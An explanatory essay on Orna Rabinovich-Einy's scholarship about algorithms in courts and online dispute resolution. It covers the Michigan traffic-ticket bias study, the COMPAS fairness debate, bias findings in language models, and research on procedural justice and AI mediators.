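# Orna Rabinovich-Einy on algorithms and fairness in courts and online dispute resolution

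## What is dispute resolution automation, and why does Rabinovich-Einy think it matters?

Orna Rabinovich-Einy is a law professor at the University of Haifa who studies how technology affects the way people settle disputes. The university lists a doctorate from Columbia University and a New York mediator's certificate among her qualifications. She wrote *Digital Justice* (2017) with Ethan Katsh, the American scholar who founded the field of online dispute resolution. In 2022 she won a European Research Council grant to study what happens to justice when algorithms take over work that judges, arbitrators and mediators used to do.

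She calls this takeover dispute resolution automation, or DRA. She does not oppose it. She thinks well-designed software could make justice fairer and easier to access, but the same software could also build in unfairness that few people would notice.

### Third parties and fourth parties

Two people who cannot settle a quarrel tend to take it to someone else, whom lawyers call the third party. The political scientist Martin Shapiro thought this pattern universal, and Rabinovich-Einy starts from it in her fullest statement on automation, *The Vanishing Third Party* (2025, published in Hebrew as *הצד השלישי הנמוג*). The third party was once a village elder or a rich neighbour. Later it was a judge, who holds a public office, applies the same rules to everyone and keeps a distance from both sides.

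In the last quarter of the twentieth century, courts in the United States, and then in many other countries, began sending cases to alternative dispute resolution (ADR), which settles disputes without a court judgment, chiefly through mediation and arbitration. A judge works out what happened and how the law applies, then decides the case. An arbitrator decides in much the same way, but privately. A mediator doesn't decide the case, but gets the two sides talking, tries to learn what each needs, and looks for an agreement that a court might have had no power to order.

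Online dispute resolution (ODR), the handling of disputes through digital technology, began in the mid-1990s, when internet trade was producing disputes between strangers in different countries, often over sums too small to justify a meeting. The early services reproduced mediation and arbitration online. Designers then began to use software for things that weren't possible in a meeting. Katsh and Janet Rifkin used the term "fourth party" for technology that supports the human third party or replaces some of what that person does.

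ODR therefore covers both a video hearing before a judge and a complaint that no official ever reads. DRA is narrower, because it refers only to algorithms replacing the human's functions. The definition on the home page of her research group, the DRA Lab's *The Vanishing Third Party*, refers to algorithms doing "many of the roles" of a judge, arbitrator, mediator or facilitator, so a system that automates much of a mediator's work can count as DRA even if it still uses a human mediator.

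### What the software does and what people still do

The online marketplace eBay built an early and very large example at the start of this century. Software first structures a negotiation between buyer and seller, and the complaint moves to a higher tier only if they fail to agree. In *The New New Courts*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh (2017) put the volume on eBay and its payment service PayPal at more than 60 million disputes a year. Automated services resolved the vast majority of them, and people handled the rest. The system relied on fixed steps and ready-made options and, as Rabinovich-Einy points out, did not need artificial intelligence.

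British Columbia borrowed the tiered idea for a public body, the Civil Resolution Tribunal. It opened in July 2016 for disputes between neighbours in shared buildings and took on small claims of up to 5,000 Canadian dollars in June 2017. Lawyers may not appear, with some exceptions. Users begin by answering plain-language questions in the Solution Explorer, and they can stay anonymous. The software uses the answers to work out whether there seems to be a valid claim and which routes are open, and it supplies template letters and other tools. If the user files a claim, the software supports a short negotiation by suggesting wording for the problem and possible solutions.

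After that, a human facilitator tries to help the parties reach an agreement and may tell them how strong the case looks. Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh expected most claims to end at this stage. If a claim goes further, the tribunal hears it in writing, by telephone or by video and gives a reasoned decision with the force of a court order. So the software does roughly what a first meeting with a lawyer and the opening of a mediation would do, but it does not decide the case.

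Australia's Amica, a government-backed service for separating couples, is a more borderline case. Its software suggests how a couple might divide their property, without a mediator. Rabinovich-Einy cites it briefly as a divorce example of the few automated negotiations that an algorithm settles. "Settles" is a strong word, since either person can refuse the proposal, though the suggested split may well influence the discussion that follows.

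The American Arbitration Association, a private provider of arbitration, has gone furthest towards automating a decision. It launched its AI Arbitrator in autumn 2025 for construction disputes that the parties argue on documents alone, and its product page, *AI Arbitrator*, now offers the service for commercial cases as well. A law firm's guide, Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), sets out the steps:

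1. The software reads both sides' position statements, exhibits and legal authorities, extracts the claims and writes a summary of the case.
2. Both parties check the summary for accuracy.
3. A human arbitrator with training in the tool reads the summary and the parties' comments, then directs the software to produce a legal analysis and a draft award.
4. The arbitrator revises the draft, issues the award and answers for it.

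The software's legal reasoning draws on the association's past construction awards, according to Georgetown Law's *AI Arbitration*. In spring 2026 the association still considered the tool unsuitable for cases with live witnesses or complicated facts. Both sides must agree to use it, according to KJK's *AAA-ICDR Introduces AI Arbitrator* (2026); otherwise the case goes to ordinary arbitration. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) reported that the tool had yet to produce an award by March 2026, which the need for both sides' consent may help explain.

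### Fairness against efficiency

In *The New New Courts*, Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh explain why courts should want dispute resolution automation. They judge it by its effect on access to justice, meaning how far people can reach and use a process for resolving their disputes, given barriers such as cost, distance and lack of legal knowledge. In their account, alternative dispute resolution (ADR) produced the "new courts", and online dispute resolution (ODR) is now producing the "new new courts".

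The new courts grew out of worry about cost and delay. At a 1976 meeting of American judges, lawyers and academics, the Harvard professor Frank Sander proposed a courthouse with many doors, each leading to a procedure suited to a different kind of dispute. Some supporters of mediation cared mainly about quality, by which they meant less hostility and more inventive outcomes, but on this account courts adopted it mainly to reduce their backlogs.

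Critics replied that the savings came from sacrificing fairness. Owen Fiss argued that settlement deprives courts of the cases they need to develop the law. Richard Delgado and Trina Grillo, among others, warned that informal, confidential sessions left minorities and women without the protection of formal procedure, and confidentiality made it hard for anyone to check whether this was happening. Repeat players are parties, such as insurers, that are often in disputes and gain experience and data from them. They could still exploit their knowledge of the law against someone in a first dispute. This debate led to a common assumption that a court can gain efficiency only by giving up some fairness, and vice versa.

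Rabinovich-Einy and Katsh think ODR could ease that trade-off. Mediation still needed a room, an appointment and a professional with limited hours, so every extra safeguard took somebody's time. Software can give each user legal information that fits the case, at any hour, and serving more users adds little cost. It also leaves a record, which a court can study to see whether some groups do worse than others, or to notice a sudden rise in one type of claim and deal with the cause.

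One example is a 2017 plan for debt cases in New York, where between 80 and 90 percent of debtors were losing by default. The software would first check whether the debtor had an absolute defence, and if so, it would not let the debtor go on to negotiate payment. This automatic safeguard would also make the process quicker. The plan was only a proposal, and providers of legal services objected that the system would favour creditors.

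The argument depends heavily on good design. The two authors warn that algorithms can learn from skewed data, carry their programmers' biases and behave unpredictably, and that stored dispute records can leak or be used for other purposes. Even a well-designed platform can fail. Rechtwijzer, a Dutch platform for divorcing couples, gave users legal information, had a neutral lawyer check their agreements and received high ratings from them, but it closed for lack of money and users.

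Near the end of the article they compare ODR in courts to a Trojan horse. Courts adopted it to improve efficiency and access, expecting it to leave their direction unchanged. That was plausible for early systems such as Britain's Money Claim Online, which mostly moved paperwork online. The newer systems use algorithms and new kinds of procedure, give software designers a say in how a case runs, and collect data continuously. A court that adopts all this has changed as an institution, even if it didn't intend to. The comparison is a little unfair to ADR. They cite it as the earlier reform that left courts' direction unchanged, but the first half of their article describes how it turned judges from distant umpires into managers and brokers of settlements. If anything, this strengthens their warning, because courts have already been through one "efficiency" reform that changed what judges do.

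In 2017, software helped people reach decisions, but humans made them. The article ends with the question of whether that distinction would last or would fade as the line between online and offline disputes had. The example of the AI Arbitrator suggests that it can fade without anyone abolishing it. A human signs the award and may rewrite every line, so the software is formally still a helper. But it also writes the first draft of the reasons, which until recently was a large part of deciding.

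### The vanishing third party

By 2025 Rabinovich-Einy had made that question the centre of her work. Her title echoes "the vanishing trial", Marc Galanter's phrase for the decline in the number of American cases that reach a full trial. She sees the disappearance of the third party as the next stage. ADR changed what the third party did, and the pandemic moved hearings to video almost overnight, but both left a human in that role. Automation may remove that human, and Rabinovich-Einy thinks it has advanced largely "under the radar" while attention was on remote hearings.

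Rabinovich-Einy is concerned because existing ideas about fair process assume that the third party is human. Research on procedural justice, which is how fair a process seems to those who go through it, has found that people care whether the third party was neutral, treated them with respect and let them tell their side. These judgments also affect legitimacy, which is people's acceptance that an institution is entitled to decide and that its outcomes should be followed. Most of those studies looked at people dealing with other people. The usual safeguards also assume human decision-makers, since a legal system puts suitable people in charge beforehand and checks their work afterwards. Besides closing individual cases, judges develop rules over many cases and tell everyone else what conduct the law allows.

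She also draws on the history of procedure to argue that process shapes outcome. Reformers promoted mediation because they expected it to lead to different results from a trial. If changing the third party's role altered the results, removing the third party probably will too. This is why she claims that the shift to automation is a change in values, society and culture as well as technique.

This shows that the old theories may not carry over, but not that justice will get worse, and Rabinovich-Einy does not claim that it will. She expects dispute resolution to become faster and cheaper, and thinks perceptions of fairness could improve or worsen. The word "vanishing" also overstates the facts she reports. She concedes that ODR has so far made limited use of AI, and a human still issues every decision at both the Civil Resolution Tribunal and the American Arbitration Association.

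Her better evidence comes from outside the formal process. Lawyers and insurers increasingly use software that predicts how a court would rule, and they negotiate based on its predictions. Scholars used to say that people bargain in the shadow of the law. Rabinovich-Einy borrows the idea from Maxime Cohen, Samuel Dahan and Colin Rule that people now bargain in the shadow of an algorithm's prediction of the law. The prediction then replaces part of the judge's influence, even though the judge is still in post and nobody has adopted an automated court.

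A practical reason for wanting a theory soon is that without one, the DRA Lab argues, automation will reflect the motives of the private platforms that sell it and the wish of court administrators to reduce their caseloads.

### The European Research Council project

The grant is meant to supply that theory. CORDIS's *Smart computers as judges*, the European Union's public record of the project, lists three measures of justice: access to justice (the barriers people meet), procedural justice (how fair the process seems to them) and substantive justice (whether the outcome is just). A system can do well on one and badly on another, and Rabinovich-Einy accepts that satisfying users is no substitute for equal outcomes. Access is a separate measure partly because of her earlier work with Avital Mentovich and J.J. Prescott. According to her lab profile, *Prof. Orna Rabinovich*, they found that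 for people on low incomes, access to justice was the main predictor of whether they saw courts as legitimate.

Rabinovich-Einy plans to study real data from research sites in France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel, run laboratory experiments, and interview people who design and use such systems. She combines these methods because researchers can seldom assign real litigants at random to a human or a machine, so case files alone rarely prove what caused a result. Experiments can do that, but only with simulated disputes. Private companies hold much of the relevant data, and many public bodies have no policy of collecting it. She intends to use the research to produce a framework for just automation, a typology of designs, model rules of procedure for courts and new methods of evaluation.

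There are few results so far. The University of Haifa's *Online Justice Systems* lists four articles from the lab: *The Vanishing Third Party*, an essay with Katsh and Talia Schwartz-Maor on how AI alters the way disputes arise, a forthcoming review of existing research on AI and legitimacy, and a study of online tribunals in Israel with Sivan Shachar and Ayelet Sela. Only the tribunal study offers new data. It compared written and video appeals by businesses over pandemic compensation. Rabinovich-Einy reports that both worked well for access and perceived fairness, and that video hearings did slightly better on fairness. The study did not compare an algorithm with a person. The four-country study of automated platforms, which would bear directly on her thesis, is not yet among the lab's listed publications.

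## Do algorithms remove bias from dispute resolution or add to it?

Rabinovich-Einy's case for technology starts from human bias. *The Vanishing Third Party* argues that everyone has unconscious biases, including judges, mediators and people deeply committed to equality. For courts, she can point to repeated findings of worse results for Black Americans. She is more careful about alternative dispute resolution. She cites a review by Gilat Bachar and Deborah Hensler whose title ends "We Still Don't Know", and confidentiality makes bias in these processes hard to study.

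Rabinovich-Einy discusses human bias most fully in *Are Litigation Outcome Disparities Inevitable?* (Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy, 2020). The paper distinguishes implicit bias, where a judge unintentionally treats similar people differently, from structural bias, where the same procedure suits some groups better than others. For example, a judge may think a nervous witness who stutters and avoids eye contact is lying. People who expect others to stereotype them tend to be more nervous, so they can do worse in court even if the judge has no prejudice.

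Training judges about bias helps a little. Judges who know about their biases and want to correct them seem able to do so, but this takes slow, deliberate thought, and a judge with a long list of minor cases has little time for it. The three authors would rather change the setting in which judges decide. Software can hide a party's appearance, ask everyone the same questions in the same order and offer the judge a short list of outcomes. The court then makes the effort once, at the design stage, instead of relying on every judge to watch for bias in every case. The authors also warn that judges who trust the design may stop looking for bias, including new kinds that the software creates.

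Rabinovich-Einy made the argument for a general audience in an October 2019 interview with the Israeli newspaper Calcalist. *75% of Lawsuits Will be Handled Online Within a Decade* (Dori, 2019) reported her view that the main benefit of algorithms could be correcting injustices caused by bias and social gaps. She wanted people to stop romanticising human justice, with its unexplained rulings and unjust compromises. She also warned that online procedures might disadvantage people who write badly, remove the chance of a judge's compassion and carry over programmers' predispositions. A human judge decided every case in her research with Mentovich, although the interview presents that research as evidence about replacing judges, lawyers and mediators with technology.

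### The Michigan traffic cases

The research concerned traffic tickets. The sums are small, but traffic courts handle more than half of all American cases each year, according to *Traffic Courts*, an article in the California Law Review, so a small unfairness there affects many people.

Mentovich and colleagues obtained records from two Michigan district courts, one urban and one suburban, which had adopted a platform called Matterhorn in 2014 and 2016. A driver using it answers questions and explains in writing why the court should be lenient. A prosecutor or police officer adds a recommendation. The judge then picks from a menu of fines combined with final charges, and rarely chooses anything else. The alternative was a short, informal hearing in the courthouse, usually without lawyers. In both settings most drivers accepted that they were at fault and wanted a lighter punishment.

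The sample had 5,232 cases, 2,713 in person and 2,519 online. The researchers left out drivers under 18, people who paid or ignored their tickets, and cases that ended in dismissal or a not-guilty finding. They adjusted for the judge, the charge, the date, where the driver lived and the average income of the driver's postal area. They measured the gap between groups in each setting and compared the two. A gap on its own proves little, since one group may have committed slightly worse offences in ways that aren't in the records. But if those hidden differences are the same in both settings, a change in the gap should come from the setting.

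| Comparison | In person | Online |
|---|---|---|
| Fine: Black drivers against all others | $6.42 higher | $0.58 lower |
| Odds of a reduced charge: Black drivers against all others | 36% lower | 5% higher |
| Fine: drivers over 35 against younger drivers | $5.36 lower | $1.31 lower |

The racial gap in fines was about 4 percent of the average fine. (The article's discussion gives the figure of over $6 for both settings combined, but the combined gap in its regression results is $3.66.) The gap in charges probably matters more to drivers, because a lesser charge puts fewer points on a licence and keeps insurance cheaper. Both racial gaps nearly disappeared online. The small age gap that remained in online fines was not statistically significant, and the researchers found no reliable difference between men and women in either setting.

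Bias plausibly fell because judges couldn't see whom they were judging, but the study can't separate this effect from the platform's other changes. Drivers wrote instead of speaking, they could take their time and ask a friend for help, and the judge worked from a menu. Matterhorn also did not hide identity completely. Judges could easily see a driver's name and date of birth, and a name sometimes suggests race. Rabinovich-Einy therefore oversimplifies her own data when she writes in 2025 that bias fell where the parties' identity was not visible.

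The menu may do more to narrow the racial gap than she suggests. Online drivers of every group did much better than those in court, with fines about $5 lower and odds of a reduced charge more than seven times as high, after the same adjustments. If the menu makes leniency the normal result, a judge has fewer occasions to be lenient with one driver and strict with another. The fixed options would then reduce the gap whether or not the judge could guess the driver's race.

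On either explanation, this is evidence about the conditions in which people judge fairly, since no algorithm chose the fines. A model trained on the in-person cases would very likely reproduce the $6 gap, and leaving race out of the data might not prevent this if the model could use postal areas as a proxy for race.

The main threat to the result is selection. Drivers chose whether to go online or to the courthouse, and those who went online may have been people whom any judge would have treated well. If the platform had attracted the Black drivers least likely to suffer discrimination, the gap among drivers still using the courthouse should have widened after the launch. Mentovich and colleagues tested for this and found no statistically significant widening. That is somewhat reassuring, but only 870 of the in-person cases came from before the launch, so the test could have missed a moderate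 change, and the detailed results are available only on request.

The researchers also had no driving histories, which judges may properly consider, and police officers recorded each driver's race by sight. Two judges decided 97 percent of the online cases, but comparing only those judges' cases in both settings gave much the same result. The article discloses that Prescott co-founded the company that makes Matterhorn and holds shares in it.

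The pattern may not hold elsewhere either. *From Roadside Stops to the Courthouse Stairs* found that Latino drivers with speeding tickets in North Carolina got harsher punishments and worse plea deals than drivers of other races. The Michigan records had no separate category for Latino drivers, so the Michigan study could not have detected a similar disparity.

Black drivers also used the platform less, making up 29 percent of hearings before the launch but only 15 percent of online cases, so the people with the most to gain were the least likely to benefit. The paper suggests targeted outreach or, more radically, making the online process the default, as British Columbia's tribunal does.

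### How bias gets into software

Rabinovich-Einy calls it naive to have hoped that algorithms would be free of human prejudice. She describes several ways bias enters them, most taken from other scholars of algorithms.

Skewed data is the most familiar source of bias. A system that learns from past decisions also learns the prejudices in them. In dispute resolution the data is also incomplete, because courts publish only some of their decisions and most settlements stay private. A model trained on the published cases therefore learns from an unusual minority of disputes. An insurer with thousands of its own settlements on file has much more complete data, so partial public data can also increase the advantage that repeat players have over everyone else.

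Bias can also enter before a dispute begins. The Ford School of Public Policy at the University of Michigan reported in 2025 on research that matched phone location data from Lyft drivers in Florida with official speeding records. Police were more likely to ticket minority drivers and charged them 34 percent more in fines, although the researchers found no discernible difference between their driving and that of other drivers. The Michigan court study covers only what happens after an officer has written the ticket. Even if a hearing, online or in person, treated equal charges equally, its outcomes would still reflect this bias.

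Designers are another source of bias. They decide which facts to collect, which outcomes to offer and what counts as a good result. Every model simplifies, and Rabinovich-Einy argues that some of the resulting errors reflect its builders' stereotypes, while the technology's apparent objectivity hides their choices. Matterhorn is a mild example of design reducing bias instead. Its designers cared about convenience and about giving judges the legally relevant information, and reducing racial gaps was not a main aim. The benefit was largely accidental, and a different layout could have caused unintended harm.

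Bias is harder to trace in systems that learn for themselves, because their designers don't write the rules the systems apply. Rabinovich-Einy writes that even when a result is obviously biased, people may be unable to tell whether the fault lies in the data or in what the system learned from it.

### The same mistake many times

She also passes on a warning that a biased system can make the same error across a whole country, while a biased judge affects only the people in one courtroom. The victims are often immigrants, poor people, minorities or people with little education, who rarely have the money or knowledge to challenge a decision.

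A hypothetical example shows why consistency can be a problem. Suppose 10,000 people bring valid claims, and 1,000 of them write poorly in the court's language. A hundred judges hear 100 claims each, and each judge wrongly rejects five, for different reasons such as impatience after lunch or distrust of tenants. That makes 500 errors. If the errors are random, about 50 of them affect the weak writers, or 5 percent of that group.

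Now suppose one model decides every case. It also makes 500 errors, so it is just as accurate overall, but it treats clumsy writing as a sign of a weak case, and 400 of the errors affect the weak writers. They lose 40 percent of their valid claims, while everyone else loses about 1 percent. Appeals widen the gap. A second judge with different quirks who was wrong 5 percent of the time would leave two or three of the earlier 50 errors uncorrected, whereas running the same model again on the same statements would leave all 400.

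The example is too favorable to the judges because it assumes that their errors are unrelated. The Michigan results suggest that judges can share a bias, in which case their errors also fall repeatedly on the same people. A developer who finds a fault in the algorithm can also correct it for all 1,000 weak writers at once, which is much quicker than retraining a hundred judges. But nobody has a reason to look for the fault when overall accuracy is 95 percent.

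### COMPAS and two meanings of fairness

Rabinovich-Einy's main example of a biased algorithm in court is COMPAS, a commercial product that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American judges have used its scores in bail decisions. She writes that it turned out to be biased against Black people because it relied on criteria such as where suspects lived and their past encounters with the police. She argues that both reflect where police concentrate their officers and whom those officers choose to stop.

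The developer's documentation supports half of this. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, lists the factors in its score for violent reoffending in a practitioner's guide: age, age at first arrest, history of violence, history of breaking court or supervision conditions, and problems with education and work. Several of these depend on contact with the police, as she says, but home area is not on the list. The full questionnaire includes questions about crime and gangs in the defendant's neighbourhood, but the company, by then renamed Equivant, stated in 2018 that most of the 137 questions measure a defendant's needs and that the risk score uses only six inputs.

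The finding of bias is also more contested than it appears in her short account. In *Machine Bias* (2016), the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their records over the next two years. Among defendants who did not reoffend, 45 percent of Black defendants had received a medium or high score, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. The opposite error favoured white defendants. Among those who reoffended, 48 percent of white defendants had received a low score, compared with 28 percent of Black defendants.

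Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong test, because a judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. That likelihood was roughly the same for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sets of figures are correct. In 2016 and 2017, Alexandra Chouldechova and, separately, Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved that an imperfect score generally can't satisfy both tests when the groups reoffend at different rates. In Broward County the recorded rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

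An invented example makes the conflict easier to see. Groups A and B each have 100 people, and 50 people in A and 20 in B will reoffend. A score flags some people in each group as dangerous. In both groups, it flags 60 percent of those who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags will reoffend, so a flagged person is equally likely to reoffend in either group.

- In group A it flags 50 people, of whom 30 reoffend. The other 20 are false alarms among 50 harmless people, a rate of 40 percent.
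- In group B it flags 20 people, of whom 12 reoffend. The other 8 are false alarms among 80 harmless people, a rate of 10 percent.

In Chouldechova's general formula, the false-alarm rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c, where p is the share of the group who reoffend, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend and c is the share of reoffenders whom the score catches. If v and c are the same for both groups and p differs, the false-alarm rates must differ. A developer can equalise them only by letting v or c differ between the groups.

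This supports Rabinovich-Einy's point about designers' values better than her own description of COMPAS does. Even with perfect data, someone would have to decide which kind of unfairness to accept. The data are also far from perfect, because records of reoffending include only the people the police caught. If officers watch Black neighbourhoods more closely, the difference in recorded rates is partly a product of policing, and Northpointe's defence relies on a skewed measure of fairness. A court that used software to predict which small claims were worth pursuing would also have to choose which kind of unfairness to accept, although COMPAS only advises a judge and doesn't settle disputes between two parties.

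### Language models

COMPAS is an older kind of system that uses a few fixed inputs, whereas large language models read whatever the parties write. The evidence on these models' biases in legal decisions is mixed. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 American federal judges. A sympathetic portrait of the defendant swayed the judges but not the model, which followed precedent. This partly supports the hope that software will ignore what it should ignore, though people who value a judge's compassion may think the model ignored something that mattered.

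*LLMs on Trial* (2025) reports less encouraging results from tests of sixteen language models on more than 177,000 versions of case facts, which varied details such as the characteristics of the people involved. The models showed widespread bias and inconsistency, and demographic details had particularly marked effects. Newer models were not clearly fairer than older ones. All sixteen are now out of date, so the results can't establish how current systems behave, but they are a reason not to assume that general progress has solved the problem.

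In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions About People Based on Their Dialect*, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues (2024) asked language models to judge hypothetical defendants from a short piece of their writing or speech, without mentioning race. The models convicted about 69 percent of those who used African American English and 62 percent of those who used standard American English. In the Michigan traffic study, the racial gap was smaller when human judges read drivers' written statements. Giving the same statements to a language model might bring the gap back, because the model could respond to the dialect even if nobody told it the driver's race.

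## What is lost when a machine replaces the judge or mediator?

Many lawyers would object to a court's software even if it had no bias, because they think a human third party does things that a machine can't. In *The Vanishing Third Party*, Rabinovich-Einy distinguishes this objection from the worry about bias. She also considers judges and mediators separately, since they do different work and a machine might replace one more easily than the other.

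### What judges and mediators do

A judge has to decide which evidence to believe, and legal rules rarely settle the case by themselves. A judge who relies on an earlier case has to work out which part of that ruling binds later courts and which part was only a passing remark, then decide whether the new facts are close enough for the ruling to apply. Several answers may be legitimate, and judges have discretion to choose between them, sometimes by weighing public policy. They are expected to give reasons for their choice, which lets the losing side see what the decision was based on and argue against it on appeal.

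Mediators' expertise is in running a conversation. They listen, ask questions and reframe what each side says, so that "you never think about anyone else" might become "you need quiet before seven in the morning". Sceptics doubt that an algorithm can match the sensitivity and creativity this takes.

These descriptions show judges and mediators at their best. In Rabinovich-Einy's own history of the courts, many judges push for settlements, and mediators often use their legal knowledge to steer people towards what a court would probably order. A rushed procedure may give the parties no real chance to speak, and they may find it disrespectful or biased. The loss from automation therefore looks much smaller when compared with an ordinary small claims hearing than with the ideal.

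### Correlation and judgment

Many AI tools work by finding correlations between cases. Rabinovich-Einy reports that the American law professor Frank Pasquale and other critics think this is very different from the analysis a reasoned legal decision requires.

Suppose a tenant sues for the return of a deposit. A program trained on thousands of similar claims might find that tenants who submit photographs usually win, and that landlords with lawyers do better than those without. It could predict the result quite accurately from those two facts, but neither is a reason to give this tenant the money. A judge would have to say what the photographs show, whether the tenant took them before moving out, and what the lease says about wear and tear. The judge should give no weight to whether the landlord has a lawyer. The program would do worst if the tenant made an argument that nobody had made before,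 because no past case would match it.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022) makes a related point about discretion. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato wondered whether computers might replace judges if the law became completely determinable. Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia doubt that it ever will. Legal language can be read in more than one way, and many common law concepts require evaluative judgment, so applying them to a new problem partly means deciding what ought to happen.

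The objection is stronger against the prediction tools Pasquale wrote about in 2019 than against language models, which can discuss the photographs, read the lease and reply to a new argument. Rabinovich-Einy accepts that language models challenge many of the older criticisms, although she also mentions their tendency to invent things. It is still doubtful whether the reasons a model writes down are what produced its answer, and people have long had the same doubt about judges.

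Rabinovich-Einy also replies on behalf of AI's supporters, who would rather replace what a human does with "something else" than copy all of it. She admits that it is unclear what this would be. One possibility is software that helps the parties decide for themselves by organising their information, analysing data about similar disputes and drafting terms. A separating couple might then reach an agreement that they understand and have chosen, without a professional nudging them towards it.

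This is a good reply for mediation, where the parties are supposed to make the decision anyway, but a weaker one for judging. People usually go to court because the other side won't agree, and a tenant with excellent software still needs someone with the authority to make the landlord pay. Helping people decide for themselves may also help one side more than the other. Rabinovich-Einy warns that unequal access to technology and information could make a negotiation one-sided.

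### Being heard and treated with respect

Replacing a human judge or mediator with a machine might matter even if the outcomes stayed the same, because people care about procedural justice as well as winning. The American psychologist Tom Tyler has done much of the research on this.

Researchers have offered several explanations of why people care how an authority treats them. One is that people take respectful treatment as a sign that they are valued members of the group the authority represents. Another is that most people can't judge whether a legal decision is correct, so they use their treatment as a clue. If the second explanation is right, polite software could make people more likely to accept a bad decision.

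Rabinovich-Einy expects people to feel less respectfully treated when a machine replaces the judge or mediator. She thinks the effect on voice, the chance to tell one's side and feel heard, could go either way. Some people will feel unheard because no person was there to listen. Others may feel more fully heard than in a courtroom, since they can write in their own time without being interrupted. She cites a study of Twitter's automated removal of abusive posts, in which users who thought the process had treated them respectfully were less likely to break the rules again. So people can apparently perceive respect, or its absence, in an automated process.

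Her own evidence comes from a survey of drivers who had used Matterhorn, the Michigan platform in the traffic-case study. In *Legitimacy and Online Proceedings* (2023), Mentovich, Prescott and Rabinovich-Einy asked whether access to justice affects legitimacy separately from procedural justice. Between December 2019 and August 2020, they emailed drivers three days after their cases ended and offered gift cards worth $15 to $30. Of 934 drivers, 216 completed the survey.

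The drivers answered questions on five-point scales. The procedural justice questions covered respect, equal treatment and the chance to be heard. The researchers devised a new measure of access to justice, based on how costly, long, complicated and convenient the process seemed. They measured legitimacy by whether drivers felt that people should obey court decisions and that courts shared the drivers' values. The researchers adjusted for courthouse, race, gender, age and education, and split the drivers at an annual income of $40,000.

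| One-point rise in the driver's rating of | Change in legitimacy, lower income | Change in legitimacy, higher income |
|---|---|---|
| Procedural justice | +0.25 | +0.64 |
| Access to justice | +0.42 | −0.09 (statistically no different from zero) |

Among lower-income drivers, the ease of the process predicted legitimacy more strongly than respect and voice did, while among better-off drivers only respect and voice predicted it. Whether drivers got the decision they wanted made no detectable difference to legitimacy in either group. Rabinovich-Einy goes slightly further than the paper when she calls access the main predictor for low-income parties, because the paper warns that a point on one scale may not equal a point on the other. The survey also can't show that better access causes people to see courts as legitimate.

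The result makes sense, since someone who loses a day's pay to attend a hearing has more reason to value a process that takes twenty minutes on a phone. It also suggests that talk of "what is lost" may reflect the priorities of people who could always afford the trip to court. But all these drivers had chosen the online route, and according to Jotwell, a site where academics review legal scholarship, the three researchers did not consider their respondents necessarily representative. Most importantly, the drivers still had a judge and gave up only meeting one in person, so their answers don't show how they would have felt about a machine.

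An earlier laboratory experiment by Ayelet Sela suggests that a human presence still matters online. Participants rated the process as fairest when they wrote to the decision-maker and received recorded video messages in reply. They rated it as less fair when the replies were written, as they are in most online courts.

### Robot judges

Chen and colleagues tested reactions to machine judges in two experiments with a large sample of Americans. Participants read a short story about a consumer arbitration, a bail decision or a criminal sentence and rated how fair the procedure was. The researchers varied whether the judge was a human or an algorithm, whether the party had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable, meaning that a person could understand how the judge reached it.

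Participants rated the human judges as fairer, a difference Chen and colleagues call the "human-AI fairness gap". The gap narrowed when the AI judge held a hearing or gave an interpretable decision, and in some circumstances the AI process seemed as fair as a human one. Rabinovich-Einy finds it especially interesting that people valued the chance to speak to an algorithm at all.

The gap closes when a machine that offers a hearing is compared with a human judge who doesn't, but a hearing raised the ratings of human judges too. The proposal is to offer people a hearing before a machine where a human process would have given them none, or to have the machine explain its decision better than a human judge would. That could be a real improvement for someone whose claim would otherwise get a few minutes of a clerk's attention. But the comparison doesn't show that people are indifferent between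 a machine and a human when both offer a hearing.

*The Roles AI Is (and Should Be) Playing in Dispute Resolution* (Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy, 2026) reports that beliefs about accuracy were the most important factor the researchers found behind the gap, although they accounted for only 29 percent of it. Voice accounted for 2 percent. The preference for human judges could therefore weaken as people learn that machines are accurate.

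The figures are weaker evidence against the importance of voice than they appear. The analysis was exploratory and relied on participants' own accounts of what they thought. It also explains the difference between the two kinds of judge, which is a separate matter from how much voice is worth. If participants believed that both judges would let a party speak, voice could matter a great deal to them and still explain almost none of the difference. Participants were also reading about strangers, and a person who has just lost custody of a child may care more about whether anyone listened.

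Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy cite a finding by Gizem Yalcin and colleagues (2023) that attitudes also vary with a decision's complexity, for example between the monetary and the mental issues in a divorce. In other research they review, people viewed AI more favourably than they did humans in the early stages of a court case and less favourably in the later ones. In a survey of dispute resolution professionals, an online platform for communicating with the court scored 3.94 on average, while using AI to assist with case handling and decisions scored 2.18, which amounts to mild opposition.

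All of this research comes from an earlier period of AI. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* came out in autumn 2022, when few people had had a sensible conversation with a computer. Participants had to imagine an AI judge from a few lines of description, and many may have pictured something like an automated telephone menu.

### Machines as mediators

The difference between replacing a judge and replacing a mediator shows most clearly in a laboratory experiment by Sela (2018), *Can Computers Be Fair?*, which compared software with humans in online mediation and arbitration. Rabinovich-Einy reports that participants thought the software fairer in mediation and the human fairer in arbitration. One likely explanation is that parties can ignore a program's suggestion but have to live with its ruling, so a software mediator's mistakes do less harm than a software arbitrator's.

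Sela's participants apparently minded a machine's power over them more than its lack of warmth. One might instead expect people to want a human most in mediation, which is supposed to depend on empathy and tact.

Language models have since made software much better at conversation. Schwartz-Maor and Rabinovich-Einy describe a 2024 study by Jinzhe Tan and colleagues, *Robots in the Middle*, which compared a model with humans at two of a mediator's tasks, choosing how to intervene in a dispute and writing the message to the parties. Evaluators judged the messages on neutrality, understanding of the context, awareness of feelings and whether they offered a path to resolution. They rated the model's choice of intervention as equal to or better than the humans' in 62 percent of cases, and its messages in 84 percent.

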